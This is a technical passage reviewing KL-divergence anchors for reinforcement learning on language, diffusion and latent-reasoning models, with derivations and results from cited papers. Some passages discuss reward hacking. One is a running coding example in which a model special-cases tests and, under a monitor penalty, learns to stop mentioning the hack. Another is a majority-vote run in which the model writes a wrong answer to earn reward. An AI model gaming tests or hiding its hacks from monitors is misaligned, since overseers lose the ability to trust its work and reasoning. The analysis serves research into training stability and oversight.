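| All tokens | Limits drift in both the reasoning and the answer | Penalizes useful changes to the reasoning |
| Output tokens only | Lets the reasoning improve while tying the answer to it | Allows unreadable reasoning and sets no limit on overall drift |
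| Tokens where the trained model is confident | Keeps its attempts varied | Coverage shifts as the model changes |
| All tokens, with less weight where the reference is unsure | Allows new choices at points of real doubt | Does not help where the reference is confidently wrong |

The effect of an output-token anchor depends on whether its penalty is in the reward or the loss. In the reward, a penalty on the patch also makes reasoning that leads to large penalties less probable. The previous section's results for this anchor assume this effect. In the loss, the penalty acts only on the output tokens, and the reward alone shapes the reasoning. In the running example with the 5% reference and the penalty in the loss, the model hacks 99.8% of the time after mentioning the hack and 36% of the time otherwise, so mentioning it raises the average reward by 0.64. A monitor that deducts more than 0.64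 for a mention would therefore train the model to stop mentioning the hack. With the penalty in the reward, the deduction would have to exceed 0.87.

### Relaxing the penalty at uncertain tokens

A small arithmetic experiment provides the clearest case for uneven weights. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) pretrained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat the longer number as if it had a familiar length. A mistake at any of these tokens always led to a wrong sum.

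The pretrained model was less certain at critical tokens than at others. The team measured certainty as one minus the ratio of the next-token distribution's entropy to its maximum possible entropy, so 1 means fully certain. Certainty at critical tokens was 0.33 below the mean for other tokens when N was 3, and 0.13 below when N was 7. The team therefore multiplied each token's penalty by the reference model's certainty raised to a power. With a power of 10, a token with certainty 0.99 keeps 90% of its penalty and one with certainty 0.67 keeps 2%.

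The team compared this weighted penalty with the standard one on a model pretrained on seven digits and then trained on eight. The model learned substantially better with the weighted penalty, for powers across several orders of magnitude. The probability of the right choice at two critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting value. But since the weights never exceed 1, the new penalty is also weaker overall, so lowering β might have produced part of the gain. Results from such a small model on such a regular task also give little evidence about where the critical tokens of a large coding model would lie.

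Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, arrived at a similar pattern while working on a different problem. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's next-token choices nearly deterministic, so its attempts stop varying. Their method, SENT, puts no penalty on the roughly 20% of tokens where the model is least certain. For the other tokens, the penalty coefficient is 0.5, except for a small group where high probability most strongly coincides with high reward. Those tokens get a coefficient of 2 because they contribute most to the loss of variety. SENT also orders the training problems from easy to hard.

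The ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model separates these ingredients. Averaging the accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem, gives:

| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 35.4% |
| GRPO with the ordered problems | 42.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty on confident tokens | 42.3% |
| The same, with the higher coefficient for the small group | 43.3% |
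| Full SENT | 43.8% |

Ordinary GRPO left the model worse than before training, which makes it a weak baseline. Reordering the problems recovered about as much as the basic selective penalty did. The ablation also didn't test a coefficient of 0.5 on every token, so it can't show whether the gain came from selecting tokens or from a stronger penalty. In Cao and colleagues' tests on larger models, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, rose from 24.4% with GRPO to 30.6% with the full method at 7 billion parameters, and from 57.5% to 65.6% at 14 billion.

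The two schemes would probably treat a new reward hack differently, although neither team measured reward hacking. Vassoyan and colleagues measure certainty in the frozen reference model. If that model almost never produces the hack, it is fairly certain of doing something else at that point, so the penalty stays on. SENT measures certainty in the model being trained. As the hack goes from rare to common, that model becomes unsure at the point where it either hacks or does not, so the penalty may switch off while the hack is spreading. The penalty would return only once the model was hacking routinely.

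### Why a short answer may be cheaper to change

*Don't Peek at the Answer* argues in a lemma that, with a penalty on every token, changing a short answer adds less to the total penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. The paper uses the k3 penalty, which is positive for each token unless the trained and reference models give that token the same probability, so the total grows with the number of tokens changed.

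The argument depends most on how the reward is computed. If the reward comes from majority voting, the model can earn it with any answer, as long as it gives that answer every time. If the reward comes from matching known correct answers, changing the final number without better reasoning rarely earns anything. Coding tests fall somewhere in between, because a patch that special-cases the tests can pass without any improvement in the reasoning.

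The lemma also assumes that better reasoning requires changes at many positions, but the previous section showed that a single early decision can be enough. Changing an answer token can incur a large penalty. After reasoning that ends in one number, the reference model may give any other number a probability of one in a million. If the trained model always writes one particular other number, that token has a k3 of 12.8, as much as 64 reasoning tokens with a k3 of 0.2 each. The lemma therefore describes a plausible tendency under particular conditions, not a general rule about token penalties.

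In the experiments, β was only 0.005, so even that 12.8 would have reduced the reward by just 0.06. By the end of the majority-vote run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model answered "1" to almost every problem. Its training reward, which included a point for correct formatting, rose from 1.35 to 2.00, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about how often "1" was correct. In one problem, the model correctly worked out the answer, −5/3, and then wrote 1. During training, divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. Training did not collapse when the model was rewarded for correct answers, which supports the view that the voting reward is essential to the lemma.

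The proposed remedy, outcome-masked GRPO, stops the reward from directly updating the answer tokens, and training remained stable with it. Training was also stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual reward gradient, but it deteriorated gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. The problem persisted with a larger model. Under majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base reached 79.8% accuracy and then fell to 75.1%, while the masked version finished at 80.3%.

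These runs are good evidence that reward pressure on the answer causes the collapse. They are weaker evidence for the lemma, which concerns the penalty, because no run changed the penalty on the answer span alone. A direct test would leave the reward gradient unchanged and raise β only on the answer tokens. The closest result so far is the UK AISI experiment, in which a penalty on output tokens led to less unfaithful reasoning than a penalty on all tokens.

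### Fixed and refreshed reference models

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the odds of a hack in the running example grow by a factor of e^(1/β) every round. With the full-path anchor at β = 0.25, a second round with a refreshed reference raises hacking from 76% to 99.4% for the 5% reference, and from 12% to 88% for the 0.1% reference. In general, n rounds give the same result as a single fixed anchor of strength β/n.

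Refreshing the reference therefore limits how fast the model changes but not how much it changes in total. It also makes accidental changes permanent. If the model stops mentioning its hacks during one round, the next reference model won't mention them either, and the anchor will then discourage the model from mentioning them again. If a developer refreshed the reference after every update, the anchor would act much like PPO's clipping, which Brown and colleagues describe as removing the incentive to move far from the previous version of the policy.

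A moving reference makes sense when the developer wants the reasoning to change substantially. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used one in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* to train models to reason more briefly. Each reasoning token slightly reduced the reward for a correct answer, while formatting and answer tokens did not. Responses became substantially shorter on mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy matched that of models trained without this reduction. A fixed reference with longer reasoning would have kept pulling the models back toward longer responses.

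### Recipes with and without a KL term

PPO for human feedback, RLOO, Reinforce++ and the original GRPO all include a KL term. DAPO, an open recipe that Yu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, removes it from GRPO. They argue that a model learning to write long chains of thought can be expected to move far from its starting point, so holding it there is unnecessary. Other projects, including GLM-5 and TMax, dropped the term for the more practical reasons given earlier.

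The KL term can still help when training is asynchronous. In large training runs, some machines generate responses while others update the weights, so the responses come from a slightly outdated model. Shah and colleagues reproduced this delay at three levels, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles. Using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, with β = 0.005, stabilized runs that were otherwise unstable, although none of the estimators gives an exactly correct gradient in this setting. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL term.

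If a team removes GRPO's built-in KL term and the task score rises, then k3 in the loss was not helping, but the team still hasn't tested an anchor on the divergence between whole responses. If it measured only the task score, it also doesn't know whether the reasoning became less readable. The anchor may have been keeping the reasoning readable, even if no one intended it to.

### Distillation as an anchor

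In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, a teacher model scores each token, and training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. This is anchoring with the teacher as the reference model and no task reward. The student usually starts far from the teacher, so the anchor changes the student's behaviour rather than preserving it.

Gradient errors matter more in this setting because no reward drives learning. Tang and Munos ran a small simulation that started far from the reference and only minimized the divergence. Differentiating k1 let the divergence grow, and differentiating k3 reduced it more slowly than the correct gradient did. They also found that correct gradients make a significant difference for language models when the divergence is large, and give on-policy distillation as an example.

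If a developer adds a task reward r, the best policy is proportional to the teacher's probabilities times e^(r/β). The student's original probabilities do not appear in this formula, so distillation protects the student's earlier abilities only as far as the teacher shares them. The student also learns the teacher's disclosure habits, so with the 0.1% reference as its teacher, it would not mention four in five of its hacks.

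An anchor that matches the teacher on every token trains the student to copy the teacher's way of reasoning as well as its answers. An output-token anchor matches the teacher only on the answer tokens, given the reasoning that the student has written, so the student can reach those answers by reasoning that the teacher would never have produced.

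## Anchoring the denoising steps of a diffusion or flow model

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a developer can anchor the reasoning, the answer or both. A diffusion model computes no such number for a finished image, because many different series of partly cleaned images can end in the same picture. Let x_0 be the starting noise, x_1, x_2 and so on the partly cleaned images, and x_K = y the finished image. (Many papers number the steps in the opposite direction.) The probability of the finished image is

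$$p(y) = \int p(x_0)\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} p(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)\; dx_0\cdots dx_{K-1}$$

This integral covers every possible sequence of intermediate images, so nobody can compute it for images of realistic size. A flow model that adds no noise during sampling follows only one path from each starting point, but *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) describes the resulting densities as too unreliable for a KL penalty.

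A single denoising step is much simpler. Its probability has an exact formula because the network predicts the mean of the next image and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argued that for an image model it makes sense to penalize only the divergence between final images, but they penalized the steps because they couldn't compute that divergence.

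### From Gaussian steps to a squared difference

At step k, the trained model draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ, and the reference model uses a Gaussian with mean μ_ref. Both have the same standard deviation σ_k. For a particular next image x, the log-ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid x_k)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid x_k)} = \frac{\|x-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

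The KL divergence is the average of this ratio over images drawn from the trained model. If an image has d pixel values, the average of ‖x − μ‖² is dσ_k², and the average of ‖x − μ_ref‖² is dσ_k² + ‖μ − μ_ref‖². The noise terms cancel:

$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \frac{\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

In a diffusion model, the mean has the form a_k x_k − b_k ε(x_k), where ε is the network's estimate of the noise and a_k and b_k are fixed numbers. Both models receive the same x_k, so the first term cancels and the divergence becomes (b_k²/2σ_k²)‖ε − ε_ref‖². In a flow model, the same derivation gives a multiple of ‖v − v_ref‖², where v is the velocity. Such a penalty is a velocity anchor. To compute it, the training code runs both networks on the same noisy image and squares the difference between their outputs. The formula already averages over every possible next image, so developers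 don't need the sampled estimators that language models require.

Suppose σ_k is 0.1 and the trained model shifts the mean of one pixel value by 0.02. The penalty is 0.02 nats, but the same shift in 10,000 pixel values gives a penalty of 200 nats. Divergences are therefore much larger than in the coding examples, and developers use much smaller anchor strengths. Fan and colleagues multiplied the reward by 10 and the divergence by 0.01 in their main experiments, which is equivalent to β = 0.001.

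Halving the noise quadruples the penalty for a given shift. With no noise, any shift makes the penalty infinite, so anchoring a deterministic flow model this way requires first adding randomness to its sampler. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes this setup for reinforcement learning on flow models, with a penalty that sums the divergences of all the steps.

### The DPOK bound and its missing gradient term

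Fan and colleagues proved that the sum over steps is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}_{x_k\sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}_k\big]$$

The bound follows from the chain rule. Each step depends only on the current image, and both models draw the starting noise from the same distribution, so the right-hand side is the divergence between whole chains of images. Penalizing it therefore anchors the full path.

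To see what training does with this penalty, suppose that the first denoising step settles an image's layout, and that the reference model chooses between two layouts equally often. The final result is either image A or image B. The first layout leads to A 90% of the time, and the second leads to A 10% of the time. Image A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The reference model produces A half the time. The exponential formula multiplies A's odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its target share to 88%. Exact training with the full-path anchor reaches this target, and the model then chooses the first layout 80% of the time.

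The training method in *DPOK* ignores the effect of early denoising steps on later penalties, so its gradient is not quite exact. Code that differentiates each token's penalty separately in a language model has the same gap. Fan and colleagues left out the term for this effect because it was less efficient to compute and training already worked well without it.

In the example, the second layout needs a much larger correction later than the first, with a divergence of 0.41 nats compared with 0.06. The shortened gradient doesn't penalize the second layout for this difference. Training therefore leads to the first layout 74% of the time instead of 80%, and to A 85% of the time instead of 88%. The error would be larger if the layouts differed more in the later correction they needed.

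Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score well on ImageReward, a model of human judgments about images and their prompts. With 104 training prompts, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while the score from a separate model of aesthetic quality barely changed (5.39 to 5.43). They also trained on the single prompt "Four roses". The original model tended to draw whiskey for this prompt because a whiskey brand has that name. The trained model drew flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. The anchor penalized this correction like any other departure from the original model, but the reward outweighed the penalty.

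### Bias from a fixed starting noise

Now suppose that the starting noise settles the layout, instead of the first denoising step. Training can change the steps, but the sampler still draws both kinds of starting noise equally often. The best policy under the full-path anchor then applies the exponential formula separately to each start:

| Start | Share of image A in the reference model | Share after training |
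|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 98.5% |
| Second | 10% | 45.1% |
| Both together | 50% | 72% |

The target is still 88%. Training falls short because the model can't move probability from the second start to the first. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, call this the initial value function bias. With V(x_0) as the value of a start, defined in the same way as the value of a finished piece of reasoning in the coding example, the optimum is

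$$p^*(x_0,y) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0,y)\,e^{(r(y)-V(x_0))/\beta}$$

The term V(x_0) reduces the boost for images from promising starts. Here, V is 0.95 for the first start and 0.25 for the second, so training makes A images from the first start only 1.09 times as common as before and those from the second 4.5 times as common. The target distribution would make both 1.76 times as common.

The bias therefore also changes the mix of images that earn the same reward. The path behind each output no longer keeps its reference distribution, since the share of A images that come from the first start falls from 90% to 69%. Lowering β to 0.30 would raise the total share of A to 88%, but only 57% of those images would come from the first start. Language models don't have this problem because they have no random starting variable that training leaves unchanged.

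The bias is greatest when the sampler adds no noise after the start, because each start then leads to one fixed image. If the first start always led to A and the second never did, A's probability would stay at 50% no matter how large its reward was.

Uehara and colleagues remove the bias by training the starting distribution too. They first generate images with the reference model and train a network to predict V from the starting noise. Next, they train a second random process to produce starts with probabilities proportional to their old probabilities times e^(V/β). Finally, they train the denoising steps from those starts. In the example, this would choose the first start 80% of the time and produce A 88% of the time. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this approach rigorously by first solving the problem for fixed starts and then finding the best distribution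 over them.

Uehara and colleagues tested their method on short DNA sequences, with a reward for predicted binding to human proteins. Their method and PPO with a path penalty both reached a reward of 0.98, but theirs had a lower divergence (82 versus 110) and produced slightly more varied sequences. However, their method also differentiated through the reward, which PPO does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the starting points.

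### Memoryless noise schedules

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias without a second model, by changing how much noise the sampler adds during fine-tuning. They call a sampling process memoryless if the finished image is statistically independent of the starting noise. Every start then has the same value V, so the unwanted term becomes a constant and cancels out. In the example, the gap closes as the two starts become more alike:

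| Chance of image A from each start | Share of A after training |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 72% |
| 70% and 30% | 85% |
| 50% and 50% | 88% |

Consider a flow model in which the partly cleaned image at time t is a mixture of t parts finished image and 1 − t parts noise, so that t runs from 0 to 1. The memoryless schedule for this model is

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-t)}{t}}$$

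The noise level falls from 14 at t = 0.01 to 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.47 at t = 0.9. The heavy early noise erases any trace of the starting point, and the light noise near the end leaves the finished image clean. The sampler also adjusts its direction to compensate for the extra noise, so the reference model's images have the same distribution at each time as they would without the noise.

The developer needs this schedule only during fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model can generate images with any amount of sampling noise, including none, and the images will still follow the target distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that within a broad family of samplers, no other fine-tuning schedule makes this possible.

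How much the bias matters therefore depends on the sampler. DDPM, the original diffusion sampler and the one used in *DPOK*'s derivation, becomes memoryless in the limit of many small steps. The popular DDIM sampler and most flow models usually run without added noise, so developers have to switch noise schedules before fine-tuning.

The switch causes numerical problems because the formula requires infinite noise at t = 0. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero. According to *Are we really tilting?* (2026), this instability leads practitioners to use schedules that are not memoryless, which biases the result. The paper shows that, for Gaussian distributions, the mean moves too little toward high reward, the spread stays too wide, and only a memoryless schedule removes the error. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*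 (2026) instead develops a version with deterministic control. It argues that aiming for the exponential formula's distribution is itself restrictive, and that the original method can be resource-intensive for large models.

The method in *Adjoint Matching* simulates a chain of images, carries the gradient of the reward backward from the finished image to each step, and trains the velocity difference to match it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared it with DRaFT-1, which optimizes the reward without a KL penalty. The two methods scored about the same on a preference model that neither had trained on (24.5 and 24.4), but *Adjoint Matching* kept more of the original model's diversity, scoring 37.2 compared with 27.4 for DRaFT-1 and 56.5 for the original. This is evidence for anchoring but not for the memoryless schedule, because every method compared used that schedule during fine-tuning.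 The support for the schedule comes from the proof and from a one-dimensional demonstration, in which the memoryless schedule led to the right distribution and constant noise did not.

### Which steps carry the penalty

With the memoryless schedule, the path divergence of the same flow model is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{path}} = \int_0^1 \frac{t}{1-t}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt$$

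The weight t/(1 − t) is 0.11 at t = 0.1 and 9 at t = 0.9. The penalty for a given change in velocity is therefore 81 times as large near the end of the process as near the beginning.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue for the opposite emphasis, with an anchor that is strong early and weak late to preserve variety. They found that early steps determine the broad kind of image, while late steps add fine detail. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) also proposes a penalty that varies over time, because coarse features form before fine ones. But once a developer changes the penalty's weights, it no longer equals the path divergence, and the exponential formula is no longer guaranteed to describe the optimum.

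Many developers already use weights that don't match the formula. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, introduced a faster training method known as RAM, which avoids simulating noisy chains. It takes a finished image from the model, adds a random amount of noise and trains the network at that point, much as in pretraining. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached the best reward of Flow-GRPO, a method that trains on whole chains, in up to 50 times fewer training steps. In the version that Passaro and colleagues use, the network learns to match the target

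$$v_{\mathrm{target}} = v + \beta\,(v_{\mathrm{ref}}-v) + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}A\,(v_{\mathrm{image}}-v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

Here v_image is the velocity along the straight line between the added noise and that image, v_old comes from a slightly older copy of the model, and α is a fixed scale. The advantage A measures how far the image's reward is above the average for its prompt. The middle term is the velocity anchor, and the last term moves the model toward images with above-average rewards and away from the rest.

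This anchor compares the networks on finished images with noise added back, rather than on the intermediate noisy images from sampling, and weights the time steps by a rule of thumb. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that both choices weaken the anchor's connection to the KL divergence.

The right anchor strength also varies between models. Jena and colleagues got high-quality images from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with a penalty weight of 10. The smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed at weights that high and worked best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 hours on an H100 GPU, so searching for the best one takes a lot of computing.

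### Rejecting images instead of computing a divergence

A developer can anchor the finished images without knowing their probabilities by training on selected outputs from the reference model, as in the coding example. Anil and colleagues call their version GRAFT. The exact selection rule discards almost every image when β is small, so they instead generate M images for a prompt, keep the K with the highest rewards and train on those.

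This simpler rule still corresponds to a KL penalty on the finished images, but with a reshaped reward. If the developer keeps the better of two images, the reshaped reward is β log F(r), where F(r) is the fraction of reference images that score below r. Only an image's rank matters, so an image with an extremely high score gets no more weight than any other image at the top of the ranking.

Keeping K of M images also limits drift, because it can multiply the probability of any image by at most M/K. The divergence of the kept images from the reference model is therefore at most ln(M/K). Anil and colleagues kept 10 of 100 images in one experiment and 1 of 4 in another, which gives limits of 2.3 and 1.4 nats. The trained network can drift further if it fits the kept images poorly.

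Ordinary diffusion training creates the intermediate images by adding noise to each finished image, so the finished images determine what the network should do at every step. Training a language model on outputs alone, by contrast, leaves its reasoning unspecified. Anchoring the output distribution is therefore less likely to cause strange intermediate steps in a diffusion model than in a language model.

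### Training only the early steps

A variant called P-GRAFT fine-tunes the network only on the early denoising steps. The developer generates complete images and selects the best ones as before, then takes the noisy version of each selected image at an intermediate step and trains the network on the steps from pure noise to that point. When the model generates a new image, the fine-tuned network runs those early steps and the reference network runs the rest. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, a small removable add-on to the network's weights, so they could switch to the reference network by turning the adapter off.

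This amounts to an infinitely strong anchor on the late steps and an implicit KL penalty on the distribution of noisy images at the handover. Both models process those images identically from then on, so their distributions of finished images can't diverge by more than their distributions of noisy images did.

The choice of handover point involves a trade-off. Selection is less reliable at an early handover, because the final reward is harder to predict from a noisier image. In a test on generated molecules, the variance in reward not explained by the partly denoised molecule was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway through and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. But early steps are easier to learn, because the distribution of noisy images is close to a plain Gaussian. Anil and colleagues prove that the difference between the function the network must learn and its Gaussian counterpart shrinks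 exponentially as noise increases.

The best results came from fine-tuning the first three quarters of the steps. The table gives scores for how well images from Stable Diffusion 2 matched their prompts after training on GenAI-Bench, a collection of image prompts:

| Training | Training prompts | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 73.5 |
| GRAFT, all steps | 70.5 | 79.9 |
| P-GRAFT, first quarter of steps | 69.5 | 79.4 |
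| P-GRAFT, first half | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| P-GRAFT, first three quarters | 71.9 | 81.0 |

P-GRAFT also reduced drift on a page-layout task. Fine-tuning the first three quarters of the steps aligned the elements better than full GRAFT did (an error of 0.053 versus 0.064) and kept the layouts closer to real ones (a distance of 9.9 versus 10.7, with the original model at 8.3). In molecule generation, P-GRAFT raised the share of stable molecules from 90.5% to 92.6%, while full GRAFT reached 90.8% with nine times as many samples.

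Anil and colleagues also tried DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the image task. It failed to improve on the original model, and adding a KL penalty made no significant difference. This comparison is weak evidence about path penalties in general, because DDPO never learned the task even without the penalty, and Fan and colleagues trained successfully with such a penalty on a different reward.

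P-GRAFT appears to conflict with the advice to protect the early steps. Jena and colleagues' method does the opposite of P-GRAFT, following the reference model early in generation and gradually shifting to the fine-tuned model. When Anil and colleagues reversed P-GRAFT, using the fine-tuned network only in the late steps, it performed much worse. Different rewards may explain the conflicting results. Anil and colleagues rewarded images for containing what the prompt described, which depends heavily on the layout. Jena and colleagues used models of human preference, whose scores a network can probably raise largely through style and detail. A developer who needs to change the composition of images has to let fine-tuning change the early steps, even though those steps also produce much of the variety.

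### Adding a reward for staying close in distribution

Passaro and colleagues compare the finished images directly. Their method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), gives each image a bonus or deduction that depends on the other images in its batch. They tested three versions, each adding its own term to the task reward.

The version based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) calculates an image's adjustment as its average distance from other images by the current model minus its average distance from images by the reference model. If the distance between images A and B in the example is 1 and the current model produces A 88% of the time, each A image gets an adjustment of 0.12 − 0.50 = −0.38 and each B image gets 0.88 − 0.50 = +0.38. If the model produced both equally often, as the reference does, the adjustments would be zero. With these adjustments at half weight and an exact KL penalty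 at β = 0.5, the optimal share of A falls from 88% to 80%.

Another version uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and the spread of image features that pretrained networks extract. The third uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people, and penalizes images that resemble the model's other images. This term doesn't involve the reference model, so it encourages variety but doesn't keep the model close to the reference.

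The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the matched comparison described earlier, with three runs per configuration. Drift is the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between 64 images from the trained model and 64 from the reference model for each prompt. Lower values mean less drift. These are the results at a score of 0.96 on GenEval, the object-arrangement task from that comparison:

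| Training | Drift (FID) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RAM with the velocity anchor alone | 120 ± 2 | 0.174 ± 0.006 |
| With the MMD term added | 111 ± 3 | 0.196 ± 0.011 |
| With the Fréchet term added | 112 ± 4 | 0.193 ± 0.011 |
| With the DreamSim term added | 114 ± 0.3 | 0.225 ± 0.022 |

*The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.*

All three versions drifted less than the baseline and produced more varied images. But the model's diversity was 0.302 before training, so even the DreamSim version recovered only about 40% of what the baseline had lost. The FID scores would not be zero even without drift, because two batches of 64 images from the same model also differ. FID is also a less independent test of the Fréchet version, which trains on the same kind of statistic.

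The advantage in drift depends on which baselines reach the target GenEval score. Only the baseline with β = 2 reached 0.96. At 0.95, the baseline with β = 3 also qualified, and its FID of 113 was close to the 111 of the MMD and Fréchet versions. Those versions still had higher diversity, at about 0.20 compared with 0.184 for the baseline. On DrawBench, a set of prompts from outside the training task, the models trained to 0.96 had FID scores of 120 to 124 with the added terms and 126 without them, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

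The effect on drift was clearer for the legible-text task. At a score of 0.96, the best baseline had an FID of 137, compared with 125 for the MMD version and 121 for the Fréchet version. The DreamSim version had an FID of 136 but increased diversity from 0.192 to 0.224. The added terms lengthened each training step by 3% to 9%.

Passaro and colleagues kept the velocity anchor in every version of DFR to stabilize training and limit drift. Their experiments therefore show the benefit of adding a term for the finished images, but not whether that term could replace the anchor. The baseline runs suggest that removing the anchor would be risky. On the text task, lowering the anchor's weight β from 5 to 2 raised the FID from 137 to 219 at the same reward. On GenEval, at a score of 0.95, the baseline had an FID of 133 with β = 1 and 113 with β = 3. With β = 1, its three runs did not all reach 0.96.

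## Anchoring latent thoughts and latent plans

Latent thoughts like Coconut's are deterministic, since the same prompt always gives the same vector. Any difference from the reference therefore makes the KL divergence infinite, as in a flow model without sampling noise. To anchor such a step, a developer must either make it random or measure the change another way.

### Adding noise to a vector

The usual way to make the step random is to treat the network's vector as a mean μ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ during training. Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe reinforcement learning on latent thoughts of this kind. If the reference model uses the same σ, the divergence has the form already derived for denoising steps:

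$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a latent thought consists of three numbers. The reference mean is (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) and the trained mean is (0.53, −0.16, 0.10), so the squared distance is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025. With σ = 0.1, the divergence is 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125 nats, which subtracts 0.03 from the reward at β = 0.25. With σ = 0.01, the same shift gives 12.5 nats.

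In written reasoning, the model's own token probabilities determine how random each step is. Here the developer picks the noise level σ, so the size of the penalty depends partly on a training setting. The developer may also remove the noise after training, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the coding model special-cases the tests whenever the first of the three numbers exceeds 0.51. With σ = 0.1, the reference model does this in 46% of attempts and the trained model in 58%. The divergence between their outputs is 0.03 nats, within the limit set by the 0.125 nats between their latents. Without noise, the reference model never special-cases the tests and the trained model always does, so the anchor has not limited drift in the model that people would use.

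Developers can instead use a distance that needs no probabilities, such as the squared distance or the angle between two vectors. Distances between hidden features are also used to reduce forgetting. *DeepLatent* uses the angle in its supervised stage. The model first learns from examples that include helper images, such as an enlarged crop. Latent vectors then replace those images, and a loss of one minus the cosine similarity pulls the hidden states at the latent positions toward the states that the real images produced. Leaving out this loss lowered accuracy on HRBench4K, a test of detail in high-resolution images, from 76.4% to 73.4%. Ablations of a distance between latents are rare. However, the target states here came from a model that had seen extra images, so the loss taught the model something new instead of preserving what it already did.

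### Anchoring the inputs to a latent block

In its reinforcement learning stage, *DeepLatent* uses the Gaussian method but applies the KL penalty to the inputs from which the latent vectors are computed, not to the vectors themselves. When the model re-examines an image, it outputs a scale, a shift and a noise level for both a grid of learned queries and the features of the original image. The training code samples the adjusted inputs, and a small network called LatentFormer turns them into up to 256 latent vectors. The penalty compares the distributions of the adjusted inputs with those of the supervised model. Because LatentFormer stays frozen, the distribution of the latent vectors can't diverge by more than those of the inputs do.

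Because the model also learns the noise level, the divergence for each number has extra terms:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2} + \frac{(\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2} - 1\right]$$

Halving the noise without moving the mean gives 0.32 nats per number, so this anchor also discourages the model from reducing exploration. But the model runs without noise after training, so the problem in the hacking example applies here too.

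The ablations vary which parts of the model reinforcement learning can change. Averaging four benchmark scores gives:

| Training | LatentFormer frozen | LatentFormer trainable |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62.3 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on text tokens | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on text tokens and latent adjustments | 63.0 | 62.5 |

Freezing LatentFormer amounts to an infinitely strong anchor on its weights. It improved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. None of these runs isolates the KL penalty, and the paper doesn't give its coefficient. In a separate test, a bonus for using latent blocks raised their use from about 25 to 40 per 100 responses. Performance did not improve, and the model often produced several meaningless blocks in one response despite the KL term in the objective.

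### Rewarding every loop but anchoring the last

A looped language model makes another comparison possible. After each loop, the model can convert its hidden state into next-token probabilities, although it samples a token only after the last loop. The earlier probabilities are effectively drafts. RLTT, the method in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, applies the reward to every draft. For a sampled token y, the reward and anchor terms are

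$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t \log P^{(t)}(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{(T)}\,\|\,P^{(T)}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here P^(t) is the distribution after loop t, A is the response's advantage, and the weights ω_t add up to 1. Suppose training raises a token's probability after the first loop from 10% to 50% but leaves the final distribution unchanged. The penalty is then zero, but if the model had only two tokens to choose from, an anchor on the first loop would measure 0.51 nats.

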